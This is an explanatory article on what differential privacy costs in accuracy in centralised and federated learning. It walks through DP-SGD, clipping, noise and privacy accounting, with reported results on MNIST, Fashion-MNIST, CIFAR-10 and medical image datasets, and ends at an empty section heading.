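# How much accuracy differential privacy costs in centralised and federated learning, and why the cost varies by dataset

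## How differential privacy adds noise to training

Differential privacy (DP) guarantees that a computation's output would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006 for statistics about the people in a database. In machine learning, the computation is training a model, and the output is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Attackers have extracted training images and text from finished models, and have inferred whether a particular record was in the training set. DP training limits such leaks by capping how much any one record can change the model, then adding enough random noise to mask the record's remaining influence. Both the cap and the noise usually make the model less accurate.

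The loss in accuracy varies widely. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2025) reports results for medical image classifiers scored by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (50% is guessing). On CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, a small network on top of a large pretrained image model scored 82.27% with DP and 82.28% without. On EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, a different network scored 69.34% with DP and 83.61% without, a loss of more than 14 points. The two experiments differed in network and strength of privacy guarantee as well as dataset. The chest model had a privacy budget of ε = 8, and the retinal model had a much stricter ε = 1.

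### What the guarantee requires

A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ by the addition or removal of a single record. (Some papers let neighbours differ by the replacement of a record instead, which makes the same ε roughly twice as strong a guarantee.) If δ is zero, then at ε = 1 no outcome can be more than 2.7 times as likely on one dataset as on its neighbour, and at ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000. The δ is a small allowance for exceptions, and practitioners keep it well below one divided by the number of records. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, report that releases of ordinary statistics typically use an ε below 1, while deep learning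 usually uses values up to 10. These higher values are less lax than they sound, because the bound holds even against an attacker who sees the parameters and controls all the rest of the training data.

The strength of a privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. In example-level privacy, a record is one training example, while in user-level privacy it is everything one person contributed. Someone with twenty sentences in a training set gets much less protection from an example-level guarantee than its ε suggests, because all twenty could change at once. Ponomareva and colleagues show that with a cap of 20 examples per person, an example-level guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ becomes a user-level guarantee of ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. An ε of 40 guarantees almost nothing, so it is usually better to train with user-level privacy directly.

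The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the result, meaning the greatest distance by which one record can change it. A count of patients has sensitivity 1. The Gaussian mechanism adds a random draw from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is σ times the sensitivity, and for ε below 1 the classical rule is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives a σ of about 9.7, so a hospital's published patient count would typically be off by about ten. That error is 0.1% of a count of 10,000 but half of a count of 20. The noise depends on how much one record can change the result, not on how many records there are, so it distorts results from small datasets most.

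Training uses the same data thousands of times, and each use weakens the guarantee. The simplest composition rule adds up the ε and δ of every step, which is valid but greatly overestimates the privacy loss. A privacy accountant is a calculation that gives a tighter total from the noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues built one for deep learning in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). For 10,000 steps, each on 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε ≈ 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem. The training run and its noise are the same in both cases, and the lower ε comes from a tighter proof. Accountants have improved since, so a lower ε in a newer paper may not reflect any change in training. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example in which a newer accountant lowers the ε of a single pass through the data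 from 1.2 to 0.59.

The DP guarantee also holds after post-processing, meaning that no further calculation on a private output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. If every noisy training step is private, the final parameters, every intermediate version of the model, and the model's predictions are private too.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest), and shifts the parameters the opposite way. A gradient has no maximum length, so one unusual example could change it by any amount. The Gaussian mechanism needs a limit on that change, the sensitivity, to set the amount of noise. DP-SGD, in the version of Abadi and colleagues, provides this limit by setting a maximum length for each example's gradient.

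The algorithm samples a batch by including each of the N training examples independently with probability q = B/N, so that B is the expected batch size. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for every example in the batch. It then clips each of them: a gradient longer than a chosen length C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, and a shorter one stays as it is. Next it sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divides by B. Finally it moves the parameters θ against the result, by a learning rate η:

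$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\left[\sum_{i\in \text{batch}} g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right].$$

Here σ is the noise multiplier. Each example's gradient must be clipped separately, so that adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, which is therefore the sensitivity. Many non-private systems clip the averaged gradient to keep training stable, but by that point one extreme example may already have determined the average's direction.

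The random sampling also contributes to privacy, because an observer cannot tell which steps used a given example. This effect, called privacy amplification, requires truly random sampling, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of DP in cryptographic collaborative learning, notes that shuffling the data does not qualify. Many training pipelines shuffle anyway. Ponomareva and colleagues criticise papers for commonly shuffling the data but reporting the ε that random sampling would have given, a practice they trace to the 2016 experiments by Abadi's team. The accuracies in such papers are still valid, but the reported ε may be too low.

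### The federated version, and where noise can enter

In federated learning, the data stay with clients, such as phones or hospitals, which send model updates to a server. DP-FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the same method to this setting. In each round, the server picks a cohort of clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains it for a few steps on its own data and computes the difference between the new parameters and the old. The algorithm clips that whole difference to length C and sums the clipped differences over the cohort. It then adds noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, divides by the cohort size and applies the result to the shared model.

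Clipping limits the total effect of a client's data on the model, so the privacy guarantee covers the client as a unit. If the clients are phones, this gives user-level privacy, which is the desired guarantee. If they are hospitals, it must hide the participation of an entire hospital, which is much harder than hiding one patient. A consortium of hospitals may therefore prefer to clip and add noise to the gradients of individual patients' records.

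The recipe above uses central noise, which a trusted party adds once, to the aggregate. Clients who do not trust the server can add local noise to their own updates before sending them. A third option is to add noise to the data before any training, after which anyone may train any model on them. Ponomareva and colleagues call this option the hardest, since the noise must protect against every possible use of the data, including someone reading the examples.

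Local noise reduces accuracy more than central noise because every client adds its own. If n clients each add independent noise of size 1, their sum carries noise of size √n, whereas central noise of size 1 would hide any single client in the sum just as well. With 10,000 clients, the local noise in the sum is 100 times larger. Distributed DP avoids this by having each client add only 1/√n of the noise. A cryptographic protocol or secure hardware then reveals only the sum to the server, and that sum carries noise of size 1. Clients no longer have to trust the server fully, but they do have to trust the protocol or hardware.

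### Clipping bias and noise variance

Clipping and noise both reduce DP-SGD's accuracy, but they need different remedies. Clipping biases the average gradient, while noise makes each step vary randomly around the clipped average without shifting it.

Clipping can reverse the direction of a training step as well as shorten it. Suppose three examples each pull a parameter up with a gradient of 1, and a fourth pulls it down with a gradient of 10. The true average is −1.75. Clipping at C = 1 changes the average to +0.5, so the model moves in the wrong direction. A larger batch or weaker noise would not correct this. The examples with large gradients are mostly those the model still gets wrong. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, measured how much of each class's gradient remained after clipping and found that a small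 C cut the gradients of hard classes far more than those of easy ones.

A larger clipping threshold C reduces the clipping bias but adds more noise, because the noise is proportional to C. Even so, Rehn and colleagues found in several of their experiments that stricter privacy, which requires a larger σ, called for a larger C. They explain that noisy training leaves more examples badly learned, and that these examples have large gradients, so a small C discards most of what the model could learn from them. This finding weakens the case for a popular way of choosing C, suggested by Ponomareva and colleagues, which is to train without noise and pick the smallest C that only slightly reduces accuracy. Their method isolates the clipping bias, but measures it on gradients that the noise has not changed.

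Most researchers nevertheless treat noise as a main cause of the accuracy loss, as the literature review in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) shows. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) divides proposed improvements into methods that reduce the noise variance and methods that reduce the clipping bias.

For example, if a model has one million parameters and is trained with a clipping length of 1 and a σ of 1, every coordinate of the summed gradient receives noise with standard deviation 1. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so the noise on the sum has length √1,000,000, or about 1,000. Dividing by the batch size reduces this to 3.9 for a batch of 256 and to 0.24 for a batch of 4,096. The signal is the average of the clipped gradients, so its length is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if all the clipped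 gradients have length 1 and point the same way.

The same arithmetic holds for a federated cohort, with clients in place of examples:

| Batch or cohort | Longest possible signal | Central noise, after averaging | Local noise of the same σ, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 224 |
| 256 | 1 | 3.9 | 62.5 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.24 | 15.6 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Client-level privacy seriously reduces accuracy when twenty hospitals train a model together, but not when ten thousand phones do. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion through a convergence proof for a related algorithm, which shows that with a large enough cohort, the bound for private training approaches the bound without privacy.

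### Larger batches and more steps

The table uses σ = 1 in every row, so the rows do not have equal privacy. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 raises the chance that a given example is used in a step from 0.5% to 8%. An example that is used more often has more chances to leak, so the privacy accountant computes a higher ε. σ must then be larger to bring ε back to its earlier value.

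Whether the larger batch still helps depends on how much σ must rise. With plenty of data, σ rises very little. In a case with ten million examples and 10,000 steps, Ponomareva and colleagues show that doubling the batch size nearly halves the noise in the average, up to a point of diminishing returns that often lies far beyond ordinary batch sizes. *Subsampling is not Magic* (Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela, 2024) explains the diminishing returns by proving that, as the number of steps grows, the σ needed for a fixed guarantee becomes proportional to the sampling rate q. The noise that matters for learning is σ/q, which in that limit no longer depends on the batch size. A larger batch still helps somewhat because it is a more representative sample of the data, so on this account small batches save computation but do not improve accuracy.

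However, when limited computation fixes the number of passes through the data, a batch sixteen times larger means one sixteenth as many steps. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) compares k ordinary steps with a single step on a batch k times larger, with the learning rate multiplied by k and σ by √k. The total noise is the same, and in experiments at ε = 3 the training curves were nearly identical across a range of batch sizes. The two approaches stop being equivalent when there are too few steps. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Rehn and colleagues found that good results needed at least about 20 steps, and that under tight privacy moderate batches could beat very large ones.

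Training can still work with a batch of 256, even though the noise in the table is almost four times as long as the signal. The noise is drawn independently at each step, while the signal tends to keep pointing in a similar direction. Over 100 steps in a steady direction, a signal of length 1 adds up to 100. Noise of length 3.9 adds up to only 39, because random vectors partly cancel and their total grows with the square root of the number of steps. A low learning rate helps because the noise averages out over many small steps before the model has moved far.

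At a fixed σ, taking more training steps shrinks the noise terms in the convergence bound of *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (2025), but it also raises ε, which weakens the privacy guarantee. By the theorem of Abadi and colleagues, σ must grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps to keep ε fixed. The accumulated noise then grows as fast as the accumulated signal, so further steps do not improve the ratio of signal to noise. Ponomareva and colleagues similarly report that, in practice, longer training at a fixed ε usually helps only up to a point. A family of algorithms called DP-FTRL cancels more of the noise by correlating it across steps, so that each new draw removes part of the earlier ones. It also needs no random sampling, which suits training on phones, since a server cannot easily draw a random sample of devices that come and go.

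For convex problems, a simpler class than neural networks, there is a theorem that puts the pieces together. With p parameters and n examples, the excess error of the best DP-SGD variants on new data is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\sqrt p}{\varepsilon n},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the ordinary cost of having limited data. The second is the cost of privacy, and it falls faster as the data grow. Neural networks fall outside the theorem, but the √p is the same square root that turned a million parameters into noise of length 1,000.

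### Measuring the loss

Utility loss is the drop in a task score from a non-private baseline to the private model. The measured loss can differ severalfold depending on the baseline. On EyePACS, the retinal network of Mokhtari and colleagues scored 80.78% at ε = 8 and 83.61% without DP, a loss of 2.8 points. Compared with the best non-private result they cite for the dataset, 95.1%, the loss is 14.3 points.

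The smaller figure is the right measure of how clipping and noise affected this network. A hospital deciding whether to require DP should give more weight to the larger figure, even though it also reflects differences in architecture, pretraining and tuning. Some of those differences result from DP itself. For example, DP-SGD can't use batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, which combines information across the examples in a batch and so makes it impossible to bound any one example's effect.

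A small utility loss can simply mean that the baseline was low, as in the chest X-ray result from the beginning. The model that lost 0.01 points kept its large pretrained part frozen and trained only a small network on top. It reached 82.28% without DP, when the best non-private result was 93.7%. A second network in the same experiments, with all its parameters open to training, fell five points, from 87.62% to 82.62% at ε = 8, and still ended with about the same score as the first.

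How large the loss appears also depends on the metric. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so the retinal network's fall from 83.61% to 69.34% removed over two fifths of its advantage over guessing. Accuracy can hide the damage entirely when some classes are much larger than others. If 90% of patients are healthy, a model that labels everyone healthy is 90% accurate, but its AUC is 50% and its macro-F1 (a score averaged over classes, so that rare ones count as much as common ones) is about 47%. Clipping most affects the examples that are difficult to classify, which often include rare classes, so a private model can move towards predicting only the common class while its accuracy barely changes. In speech recognition, lower scores are better, because word error rate counts mistakes as a percentage of the words spoken. A rise from 5% to 7% is a loss of two percentage points, but it also means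 40% more errors.

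## Handwritten digits and clothing images, trained centrally and across clients

MNIST is a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, and a classifier has to identify the digit. Simple classifiers already do this well, so MNIST is useful for studying DP even though it is a poor test of new networks. If a small network classifies 98% of the digits correctly without DP, the extra errors when it is trained with DP must come mostly from clipping, noise and the training settings that go with them.

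### Digits on one machine

Abadi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on MNIST with a small network. The network first reduces the 784 pixel values of an image to 60 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. A single hidden layer of 1,000 units then feeds ten outputs, one for each digit. Without differential privacy, the network reached 98.30% accuracy on the test images after about 100 passes through the training data.

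The private version had the same layers and batch size of 600. The researchers clipped each layer's gradient to a maximum length of 4 and added noise at every training step. They also added noise to the PCA, because it computes its directions from the private images. The privacy guarantee covers one image, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | Test accuracy | Utility loss (points) | Errors per 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
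| No privacy | 98.30% | – | 17 |
| 8 | 97% | 1.3 | 30 |
| 2 | 95% | 3.3 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 8.3 | 100 |

At ε = 8, the network lost 1.3 points of accuracy, which almost doubled its number of mistakes. Reducing ε from 8 to 2 lowered accuracy by another two points, and reducing it from 2 to 0.5 lowered it by five more. The network also reached 90% at ε = 0.25, but only with δ = 0.01, which is too weak to protect the training images. A procedure that published about 600 of the 60,000 images at random would satisfy that δ.

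Later methods closed much of the remaining gap. The 2020 paper *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* reported over 98% accuracy at an ε of about 3, using hand-designed image filters that were not trained on the private data.

MNIST loses so little accuracy because its images resemble each other. The training set has about 6,000 examples of each digit, so a batch of 600 holds around 60 sevens, most of which look much alike. Their gradients point in similar directions and add up, while the noise partly cancels from step to step. DP hides what is peculiar to one image, which a digit classifier hardly needs. Having only ten classes also helps, since each has many examples, but it can't be the whole explanation. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, also has ten classes, yet the private model of Abadi and colleagues lost about seven points on it at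 ε = 8.

MNIST also needs only a small model. Using PCA to reduce the 784 pixels to 60 inputs cuts the network from about 795,000 parameters to about 71,000. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so PCA makes the vector about 3.3 times shorter. Leaving PCA out lowered accuracy by about two points at ε = 2, even though PCA itself uses some of the privacy budget.

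However, two other results from the same experiments show that the number of parameters is only a rough guide to accuracy. Projecting the images onto random directions also shrinks the input, but accuracy was only about 92.5%, well below that with PCA. A smaller network therefore helps only if it keeps the information that distinguishes the digits. Adding hidden units did not lower accuracy, although each unit adds parameters and therefore noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest that larger networks may tolerate noise better, but say this needs further analysis. Batch size and noise level affected accuracy far more than network size.

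### Clothing images across 6,000 clients

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, with ten kinds of clothing instead of digits. It is somewhat harder, because a shirt can look like a coat. In *Federated Learning with Sparsified Model Perturbation*, Hu, Guo and Gong (2022) divided its training images evenly among 6,000 simulated clients, about ten images each. In every round, 100 clients trained a network of about 1.6 million parameters. The privacy guarantee covered all of a client's data, at ε = 1.01.

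The paper's text reports that accuracy fell 15.2 points, from 86.61% with ordinary federated averaging to 71.40% with DP-FedAvg. Its results table gives 86.98% and 72.72%, a loss of 14.3 points. The mismatch matters little because the private result had a standard deviation of 3.7 points between runs, compared with 0.1 without privacy. All of these figures are the best test accuracies from any round, which makes both methods look slightly better than they would in use.

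The size of the noise explains why the loss is so much larger than on centralised MNIST. The clipping length was 1 and the noise multiplier was 1.4, so after averaging over 100 clients, each coordinate carried noise with a standard deviation of 0.014. Over 1.6 million coordinates, the noise vector has a length of 18, while the average update has a length of at most 1.

Hu and colleagues used distributed DP instead of fully local noise, which would have been ten times worse. Each client added noise of only 0.14 per coordinate, one tenth of the full amount, and a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation hid the individual updates from the server.

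| Where the noise enters | Noise added by each client, per coordinate | Noise in the average, per coordinate | Length of the noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrally, by a trusted server | 0 | 0.014 | 18 |
| By clients, with secure aggregation | 0.14 | 0.014 | 18 |
| By clients, with no protection for single updates | 1.4 | 0.14 | 177 |

Secure aggregation works with whole numbers from a limited range, but Gaussian noise can take any value. Wang, Jia and Song (2020), in *D2P-Fed*, therefore drew noise from a discrete Gaussian, a bell curve restricted to evenly spaced values. They tested it on ten million MNIST-like digits spread over 100,000 clients, with 100 clients in each round. At the same privacy budget, accuracy was 4.7% higher than with cpSGD, an earlier method that uses binomial noise. This is mainly because the total privacy loss from binomial noise is hard to bound tightly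 over many rounds, so cpSGD has to add more noise in each round.

In the method of Wang and colleagues, all the clients in a round generate the same noise from a shared random seed, and each adds an equal share of it, because independent discrete Gaussian draws do not add up to another discrete Gaussian. If even one client passes the seed to the server, the server can subtract all the noise.

### Sending only part of each update

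Hu and colleagues recovered more than half of the lost accuracy by having clients send fewer numbers. In each round, the server picks the same k coordinates for every client. Each client trains as usual, sets all the other coordinates of its update to zero, clips the result, and adds noise only to the k chosen coordinates. The length of the noise then depends on √k instead of the square root of the full number of parameters. Sending 0.5% of the coordinates, about 8,000 numbers, reduces the length of the noise from 18 to about 1.3.

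The server has to choose the coordinates without looking at private data, because even knowing which parts of the clients' updates are largest would reveal something about their images. Hu and colleagues had the server train the current model briefly on 1,000 public images and select the coordinates that changed most. With 0.5% of the coordinates, this method reached 80.76% accuracy at the same ε of 1.01. The "public" images came from the Fashion-MNIST training set, so they matched the clients' data better than most real public data would.

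Most of the gain doesn't depend on public images, though. Choosing 40% of the coordinates at random, which requires no data, gave 79.88% accuracy. Accuracy was only 56.04% when 0.5% were chosen at random, because this discards nearly everything the clients have learned. In the convergence bound that Hu and colleagues prove, one error term grows as k shrinks and the privacy term grows in proportion to k, so the best k is an intermediate value.

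Where it lies depends on the privacy budget, as their tests on Fashion-MNIST show:

| ε | 80% of coordinates, at random | 10%, at random | 0.5%, selected with public images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | 81.89% | 77.76% | 81.10% |
| 1.01 | 79.82% | 77.59% | 80.76% |
| 0.58 | 53.39% | 75.80% | 78.76% |
| 0.44 | 29.26% | 74.54% | 76.90% |

At ε = 2.02, clients have little reason to send less of the update. At ε = 0.44, the model is nearly useless if they send most of the update, but it still reaches 76.90% accuracy if they send only 0.5% of it.

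The table also suggests that the 15-point loss of DP-FedAvg overstates how much accuracy must be given up for privacy at ε = 1. Dropping a random fifth of the coordinates shortens the noise vector by only 11%, yet it raised accuracy from 72.72% to 79.82% and made the runs much more consistent. Such a small change in noise is unlikely to have this effect unless training was close to collapse, and the steep fall in accuracy between ε = 1.01 and ε = 0.58 also suggests that it was. Slightly less noise or a lower learning rate might have recovered several points without any sparsification.

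This does not seem true of every dataset. Hu and colleagues ran the same comparison on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, using a network of 3.4 million parameters. Accuracy fell from 88.47% to 72.46% with DP-FedAvg, and dropping a random fifth of the coordinates raised it by only 1.4 points. It rose gradually as the clients sent fewer coordinates, reaching 77.07% when these were chosen at random and 81.12% when they were chosen using public images.

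### A twenty-point loss on MNIST with ten clients

Banse, Kreischer and Oliva i Jürgens (2024), in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy*, report a far larger loss of accuracy on MNIST than Abadi's team, with a far weaker guarantee. They split the 60,000 training images at random among ten clients. Each client ran DP-SGD on its own 6,000 images, adding noise locally at every gradient step, so the guarantee covered individual images. After 30 rounds the model scored about 75%, compared with more than 95% without DP. Accuracy was no better even at ε = 100, which guarantees almost no privacy.

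Banse and colleagues tried privacy budgets of ε = 10, 50 and 100. The model learned faster with higher budgets but reached the same final accuracy with all three. These results do not fit the explanation that noise from having so few clients limited accuracy. If it had, a tenfold increase in ε should have raised the final accuracy.

The other settings, which all three runs shared, are a likelier cause. With clipping at 1.2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the clipped gradient can move the model by at most 0.012 in one step. The limit in the experiments of Abadi and colleagues was about 0.21 for each layer, some 17 times as large. The non-private model of Banse and colleagues had the same low learning rate, but its gradients were not clipped. The private model probably hadn't moved far enough after 30 rounds. Banse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune their settings.

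They also divided ε equally among the 30 rounds, which amounts to the simplest composition rule. A modern privacy accountant would have allowed less noise for the same total ε. The 75% figure is best read as evidence of the risk of running DP-SGD with settings chosen for ordinary SGD. It is weak evidence about how much accuracy must be lost to privacy on MNIST, or about federated learning with ten clients.

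### Why more clients help

The number of clients does matter when they add their own noise. Suppose that each of m clients adds an independent random draw zᵢ, with mean zero and standard deviation s, to a coordinate of its update. The server averages the updates, and the variance of the noise in the average is

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_i\right)=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m \operatorname{Var}(z_i)=\frac{m s^2}{m^2}=\frac{s^2}{m}.$$

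The standard deviation is the square root of this, s/√m. The first step works only because the draws are independent. If all the clients added the same draw, averaging would not shrink it. If the clients agree on how the model should change, averaging does not shrink the useful part of their updates either. Going from 20 clients to 100 therefore improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and halving the noise takes four times as many clients.

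In *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained models across clients that each held 600 MNIST images or 500 CIFAR-10 images and added Gaussian noise to the parameters they uploaded. They report that raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on MNIST by 5.57 points with 20 clients and 1.62 with 100, and on CIFAR-10 by 14.19 points with 20 clients and 11 with 100. These standard deviations are in the units of the parameters and are not noise multipliers.

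Those figures mix two set-ups, since the MNIST clients took 50 training steps between uploads and the CIFAR-10 clients took 200. With 50 steps on both datasets, the CIFAR-10 losses are larger:

| Clients | Strong noise left in the average | MNIST, weak to strong noise | Loss | CIFAR-10, weak to strong noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.022 | 97.86% → 92.29% | 5.57 | 60.23% → 42.69% | 17.54 |
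| 50 | 0.014 | 98.41% → 95.40% | 3.01 | 70.98% → 53.76% | 17.22 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 98.94% → 97.32% | 1.62 | 75.38% → 62.02% | 13.36 |

More clients helped on both datasets, though not in proportion to the noise. Between 20 and 100 clients, the noise in the average fell by a factor of 2.2, while the loss fell by a factor of 3.4 on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10. Some of the improvement may have come from extra training data, because every client brought its own images and 100 clients had five times as much data as 20. With weak noise, the extra data alone raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 15 points. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of averaging from that of more data, although in practice a larger federation usually gets both.

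The comparison between datasets has a similar problem. Sun and colleagues trained LeNet-5, which has roughly 60,000 parameters, on MNIST, and ResNet-18, which has about 11 million, on CIFAR-10. With the same noise per parameter, ResNet-18's noise vector is about 13 times longer, so the network trained on photographs, which are harder to classify, also received far more noise in total.

The gap between the two datasets appeared only under strong noise. With 20 clients and a noise standard deviation of 0.01, MNIST lost 1.17 points of accuracy and CIFAR-10 lost 1.24. At 0.1, MNIST lost 5.57 points and CIFAR-10 lost 17.54. At 1.0, training failed on both datasets, whatever the number of clients. Two datasets that lose similar accuracy under mild noise can therefore differ greatly at the noise level that a strict privacy guarantee requires.

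Sun and colleagues give no ε for these accuracies, so their accuracy losses can't be compared with those of Hu's team at a known privacy guarantee. Their main result is a proof that, for a broad class of models, the privacy loss in federated DP levels off at a constant as the number of rounds grows. Earlier analyses imply that it keeps growing unless the noise grows too. If the privacy loss does level off in practice, long training needs much less noise than the usual accounting suggests.

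However, the proof compares only the final models trained on two neighbouring datasets. In federated learning, clients also receive the model after every round, so a curious client that stores all these versions has more information than the proof assumes. The ordinary accounting gives a higher ε but covers the whole sequence of models.

### Uneven data across clients

Real clients rarely hold similar data. One person photographs dogs and another photographs food, and a model drifts towards the images of the client it has just trained on. Sun and colleagues tested very uneven data, using a random split that gave most clients images from only a few classes. With 100 clients and strong local noise, MNIST accuracy still reached 97.32%, so a model can be accurate despite uneven data and local noise if the task is easy and there are enough clients.

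Banse and colleagues got worse results on FEMNIST, which groups handwritten digits by the person who wrote them. Without DP, the model reached about 98% accuracy, though it needed more rounds than on MNIST. With DP, training did not really converge. The clients used the same untuned settings that had reached only 75% on evenly divided digits, so the differences between writers may only have worsened training that was already failing.

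In *Differential Privacy Meets Federated Learning under Communication Constraints*, Mohammadi, Bai and colleagues (2021) give a cleaner account of how noise and uneven data combine. They divided MNIST among 100 devices, gave each device images of only two digits, and trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Devices clipped their gradients and added noise before uploading them. When only one device took part in each round, the early rounds were extremely unstable, and more so with privacy. This is to be expected, because a single device pulls the model towards its own two digits and no other devices average out its noise.

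Mohammadi and colleagues also prove a bound on the squared distance between the trained model and the best one. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the part of the bound due to privacy noise is proportional to

$$\frac{d\,E^3}{M\,n^2\,\varepsilon^2\,T},$$

where d is the number of parameters, E the number of local steps in a round, M the number of participating devices, n the number of images on each device, and T the total number of local steps. The M in the denominator is the averaging effect from above, since a variance falls in proportion to the number of clients. More data on each device helps even more. Doubling n divides the term by four, because each image then has less influence on its device's update.

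No term in the bound contains both unevenness and ε, so under this bound uneven data add to the damage from noise without multiplying it. The proof covers only strongly convex problems, such as suitably regularised logistic regression, so the interaction could still be worse in neural networks like the one that failed on FEMNIST.

The privacy guarantee in this work is also weaker than the stated ε suggests. Mohammadi and colleagues' formula sets the noise for one upload and doesn't account for repeated participation. If ten of the 100 devices take part in each of 100 rounds, a typical device uploads ten times, and under simple composition its total ε is ten times the stated one.

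FedProx, a remedy for uneven data, may also reduce the need for noise. It penalises each client for moving its parameters away from the shared model, which limits the drift. Sun and colleagues trained pairs of CIFAR-10 models on datasets that differed in one image, and measured how far apart the models ended up. A moderate penalty reduced the distance from 31.33 to 18.52 and left accuracy about the same, at 60.94% compared with 60.67%. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the distance to 6.34 but lowered accuracy by more than four points. Sun and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound for FedProx that improves as the penalty grows. The measured distances alone are not a DP guarantee, because they cover only a few pairs of datasets.

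### Does noise ever improve accuracy?

Some researchers argue that noise can make a model both more accurate and more private. In *The Paradox of Noise*, Jafarigol and Trafalis (2023) explore this idea for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, in centralised and federated training. They start from the well-established effect that a little noise during training can improve accuracy on new images. A network with millions of parameters can memorise its training images and then do badly on new ones, and noise makes memorising harder. This is a form of regularisation, the general name for methods that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

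In the central design, extra layers add Gaussian noise to the signals passing through the network during training. The design does not limit how far one image can change the parameters, so a larger standard deviation does not imply any particular ε. The networks also use batch normalisation, which DP-SGD cannot use.

The measures Jafarigol and Trafalis propose do not fill the gap. Their "price of stability" is test accuracy with noise divided by test accuracy without it. They read a low value as a sign that a model has less potential for private use, while a value above 1 means the noise helped accuracy. The ratio measures how well a network tolerates one kind of disturbance, but a network could score above 1 and still reveal its training images.

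Sun and colleagues had clients add noise to the parameters they uploaded, and tested 18 combinations of two datasets, three client counts and three numbers of local steps. In every combination, accuracy fell when the noise rose from 0.001 to 0.01, and fell again when it rose to 0.1. Some of the drops were tiny. With 50 clients and 50 local steps, one increase in noise lowered MNIST accuracy from 98.41% to 98.33%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Researchers who tested only those two noise levels could easily report that noise leaves federated accuracy unchanged.

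DP training has a regularising effect, which Abadi and colleagues observed on MNIST. Their private network scored almost the same on its training images as on new ones, whereas the non-private network's gap between the two scores widened as it trained for longer. But the non-private network was still more accurate on new digits, at 98.30% against 97% for the private one at ε = 8. MNIST has so many similar examples that overfitting lowers accuracy only slightly, so regularisation helps little.

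## Everyday photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and aeroplanes. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Both are harder to classify than MNIST, because two photographs of dogs look much less alike than two handwritten sevens. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a given privacy budget has risen a lot since 2016, so part of the early loss came from the training methods rather than the privacy guarantee itself.

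Abadi and colleagues reached 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, 70% at ε = 4 and 73% at ε = 8, all with δ = 10⁻⁵. They first trained the network without DP on CIFAR-100, which they treated as public. They then kept its convolutional layers, which detect edges, textures and shapes, and used DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 to train only the later layers, which use those features to predict the class.

The seven-point loss at ε = 8 is the difference between 73% accuracy with DP and 80% without it, both with the same pretrained layers. The same architecture reached about 86% without DP when trained entirely on CIFAR-10, and measured against that, the loss was about 13 points. The best network of the time reached about 96.5%, which puts the loss at more than 23 points.

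### Fixed features that beat learned ones

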